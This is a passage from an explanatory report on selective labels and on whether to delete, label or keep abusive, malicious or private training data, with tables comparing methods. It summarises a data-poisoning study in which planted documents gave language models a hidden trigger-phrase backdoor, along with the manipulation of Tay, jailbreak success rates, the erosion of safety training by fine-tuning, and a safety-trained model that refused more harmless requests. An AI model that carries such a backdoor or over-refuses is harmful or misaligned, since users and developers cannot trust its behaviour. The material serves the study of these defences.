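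Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds barely helped, as expected, since they had passed much the same filter. Doubly robust estimation failed badly, but the simulation violated its conditions because applicants below the cutoff had no chance of acceptance. In runs where decisions affected scores more strongly, a more sophisticated form of reject inference, from *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, matched the loss of a model with full data. Yet it ended further from the stable point than robust retraining did, so ending closer to that point may matter little for predictions.

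Developers can combine these methods. For instance, accepting a few cases at random can provide known propensities for weighting and an estimate of the limit that robust retraining needs.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | The pass rate for each kind of case, always above zero | Very low pass rates make it noisy, and unrecorded reasons for selection leave it biased |
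| Doubly robust estimation | Overlap, and an accurate model of either outcomes or propensities | Both models are wrong, or some cases are never kept |
| Reject inference | Rejected applicants' features and an assumption about how they would have repaid | A wrong assumption puts the old error back into the training data |
| Comparing decision-makers | Similar cases assigned to people who differ in leniency | Everyone rejects the same cases, or the exact formula's conditions don't hold |
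| Exploration | Some chance of acceptance for every kind of case, with a record of that chance | The possible harm is unacceptable, or the cases are too rare to learn from |
| Robust retraining | Valid limits on the outcomes of rejected cases | The limits are wrong or too wide, and good applicants may remain rejected |

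## What is gained and lost by keeping bad interactions instead of discarding them?

Weighting and exploration are meant to recover the mix of data that existed before filtering. Developers don't always want that mix back, because some of the rejected interactions really were abusive, malicious or private. Developers can delete these interactions or keep them in a form that teaches the model what to avoid.

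### What filtering protects against

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within hours it was repeating users' offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the tweets two days after the launch. Because part of Tay's output was plain repetition, the episode is better evidence of how quickly people will attack a public chatbot than of what a model learns from their messages.

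Bad messages are also common without coordination. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to be of poor quality. They considered 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, rude or inappropriate.

An attacker can change how a model behaves by planting a small number of documents in its training data, which is called *data poisoning*. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a secret trigger phrase. They found that a small, nearly constant number of documents was enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning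 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

Using a larger dataset therefore doesn't reduce the threat. Suppose one in a million logged conversations is malicious and a filter catches 90% of those. A training set drawn from 100 million conversations would still contain 10 malicious ones, and one drawn from 10 billion would contain 1,000. Large models may tolerate random junk, as the experiments on unfiltered web text found, but that finding may not apply to text planted on purpose.

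Souly and colleagues did not test whether the poisoned behaviour survives safety training, and further training on clean text weakened a similar attack. Anthropic cautions that the poisoning result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Filters also protect people whose details appear in the data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent language model whose developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and removed duplicates to reduce memorisation.

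Filtering has been especially effective against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a block list, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of related biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

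The filtered models also resisted relearning the filtered-out material during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't recall them.

O'Brien and colleagues used a crude block list. A classifier reviewed the documents the list flagged for the final stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, which a search tool might provide.

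### What deletion leaves behind

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a few documents contain it. They expect it to work less well for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts.

In a controlled test, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) trained the same image generator on sets of pictures that differed in how many a classifier had labeled unsafe, such as those showing violence or nudity. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which were meant to elicit unsafe images.

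| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1.2%, the original mix | 20.6% |
| None, according to one classifier | 16.6% |
| None, according to all four classifiers | 13.6% |

On ordinary prompts, every version produced unsafe images about 1% of the time. Filtering made the model harder to misuse with no measurable loss of image quality, but much of the risk remained. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed can't account for the remaining risk, because only 1% of the pictures that passed the single classifier were flagged by at least two of the other three. The researchers think the model can combine parts of safe pictures into unsafe ones.

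Later training reduced the benefit. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small collection of attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe, the unsafe rate of the model trained without flagged pictures rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the one whose training data contained 9.6% unsafe pictures, but its advantage shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

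The proportion of bad examples mattered more than their number, unlike in the poisoning experiments. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a set of 7.9 million and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. The difference from the poisoning experiments may be because clean text never contains the secret trigger phrase, so it can't teach a different response to it, whereas safe pictures counteract unsafe ones.

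Harmless data can weaken a chatbot's safety training too. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that safety-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers. An analysis of one model's internal activity suggests that the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more compliant in general. Toxicity filters miss the examples responsible because they look harmless.

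Deletion can also leave a model less able to recognise what it should avoid. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but worse at identifying it. A developer who wants to use the model as a moderator needs it to identify toxic text well. Filtering for quality also made the model worse at identifying toxic text, and it made the model write more of it.

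### Keeping bad text with a label

A developer can instead keep bad text and mark it as bad. A classifier scores each sentence, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it for training. When people use the model, it always generates text after a "good" marker. The model learns from all the text, but its output should resemble only the good part.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared labelling with filtering as ways to reduce toxic language, personal information and Python code that broke style rules. Their models had 124 million parameters. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the model's text averaged 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with labels. The model trained with labels also did slightly better than the ordinary one on a reading test. Labels worked better when used throughout training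 than when added near the end.

Filtering also greatly reduced bad outputs, and it beat labelling on code style. But for personal information and code, it lowered scores more than any other method on the researchers' main measure of ability, which was how closely a model's text matched that of a much stronger model. On a more practical test of coding, however, the filtered model solved about as many problems as the ordinary one when both had 100 attempts at each problem.

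Korbak and colleagues also used the bad text as negative examples. If the model gives a token probability p, training on a good sentence increases log p, while training on a bad sentence increases log(1 − p), which lowers p. The resulting model was the hardest to provoke into toxic language, but it did very badly on the reading test and was the easiest of the models trained with feedback to provoke into revealing personal information. Most words in an offensive sentence are harmless, but the method makes them all less likely. Negative training had no clear advantage over deletion in the veto-model experiments either.

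In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using labels, filtering and rewriting. Another model rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. Attacks on the trained model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for ordinary training. The model did no worse on benchmarks, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests. These results come from all the methods combined, so they don't isolate the effect of labels. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models from this project weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones, which fits the distinction between what a model knows and what it tends to do.

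### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text could be useful even without labels. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They then *steered* each model by shifting its internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

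| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

According to the researchers, a model with few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering against toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. Beyond 10%, however, toxicity after steering rose again.

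Strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so its toxicity score of 2.6 overstates the practical gain. With weak steering, its loss was only 2.65. The C4 model needed medium steering to reach a toxicity score of 28.3, and its loss was then 2.72, so the weakly steered 4chan model did better on both measures.

The benefit depended on the method of correction. Direct preference optimisation brought the toxicity score to 27.5 with 10% of the training data from 4chan and 38.9 without it, while ordinary fine-tuning brought it to 37.6 and 39.3. Perspective API scored these outputs, so the results miss any toxicity it fails to detect. Without any correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. That is a serious drawback if the developer publishes the model, because anyone who downloads it can switch the steering off.

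### Trusting some users less

A developer can also judge the people who supply the data. Ju and colleagues trained a 128-million-parameter classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using messages and labels from simulated users, half of them helpful and half trolls. Some trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while others submitted only subtle abuse and labelled it safe. Their methods treated a message as suspect if a model trained on other parts of the data disagreed with its label.

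| Method | Error with trolls who give wrong labels | Error with trolls who label subtle abuse safe |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect messages | 19% | 31% |
| Remove users with many suspect messages | 23% | 38% |
| Remove such users and other suspect messages | 12% | 28% |
| Score each message partly by its author's record | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all trolls' bad examples perfectly | 8% | 5% |

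The scoring method gives unreliable users less influence without automatically excluding them. A message's score is

α · (trust in the message) + (1 − α) · (average trust in the author's other messages).

With α = 0.5, a doubtful message with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if its author's other messages average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. The method still drops messages below a cutoff rather than only down-weighting them.

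Every form of removal did worse than keeping everything when the trolls labelled subtle abuse as safe. Only 22% of the messages that the scoring method removed were the trolls' bad examples, probably because the model had learned the trolls' standard and then treated honest labels as errors. Real chat logs resemble this case because users don't label their own abuse. Even so, the methods that considered a user's whole record also improved troll detection in conversations from BlenderBot 3.

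### Who benefits from each option?

Labels only partly help groups whose text a filter wrongly rejects. Suppose the filter in the dialect example labels conversations instead of deleting them. A model that learns the labels perfectly and is prompted with the "good" label will produce dialect conversations 16.5% of the time, which is the same as their share of the data left after deletion. But the model has trained on the 50 dialect conversations labeled "bad", which should help it understand people who write that way. Using the rejected conversations as negative examples would be worse for these users, because training would push the model away from their language.

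Methods that assess users can penalise honest people with unusual views, and so can filters for malicious curation. Against trolls who gave wrong labels, only 54% of what the most accurate method removed was bad.

Labelling bad interactions works better for abusive language than for personal information. A model may reveal a phone number it saw in training, even if the number followed a "bad" marker, but it can't memorise one that was removed from its training data. Redacting the number protects its owner and keeps the rest of the conversation. But filters miss some details. With every method that Korbak and colleagues tried, including filtering, models revealed more personal information as an adversary refined its prompts over ten rounds.

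Filtering and labelling both require a classifier to score the data, which takes little computing compared with training. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. Rewriting the data takes more computing than scoring it because a language model has to generate the new text. Maini and colleagues had one generate over 100 billion tokens.

Much of the evidence for keeping bad data comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, so it may not hold for today's largest models.

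| Option | Safety | Wrongly rejected groups | Privacy | Size of models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Works well for knowledge, less well for tendencies | Lose their records | Best, if the filter finds the details | 6.9 billion parameters for knowledge, up to 3.6 billion for images |
| Label | Far fewer bad outputs | Model may understand them but avoid their language | Details stay in the training data | 124 million, or 1.7 billion combined with other methods |
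| Use as negative examples | Depends on the task | Training discourages their language | Details stay in the training data | 124 million |
| Keep and correct later | Worse until corrected | Keep their records | Details stay in the training data | 1 billion |
| Judge users by their record | Helps against some trolls and backfires against others | Honest dissenters may lose influence | Developer must link messages to users | 128 million |
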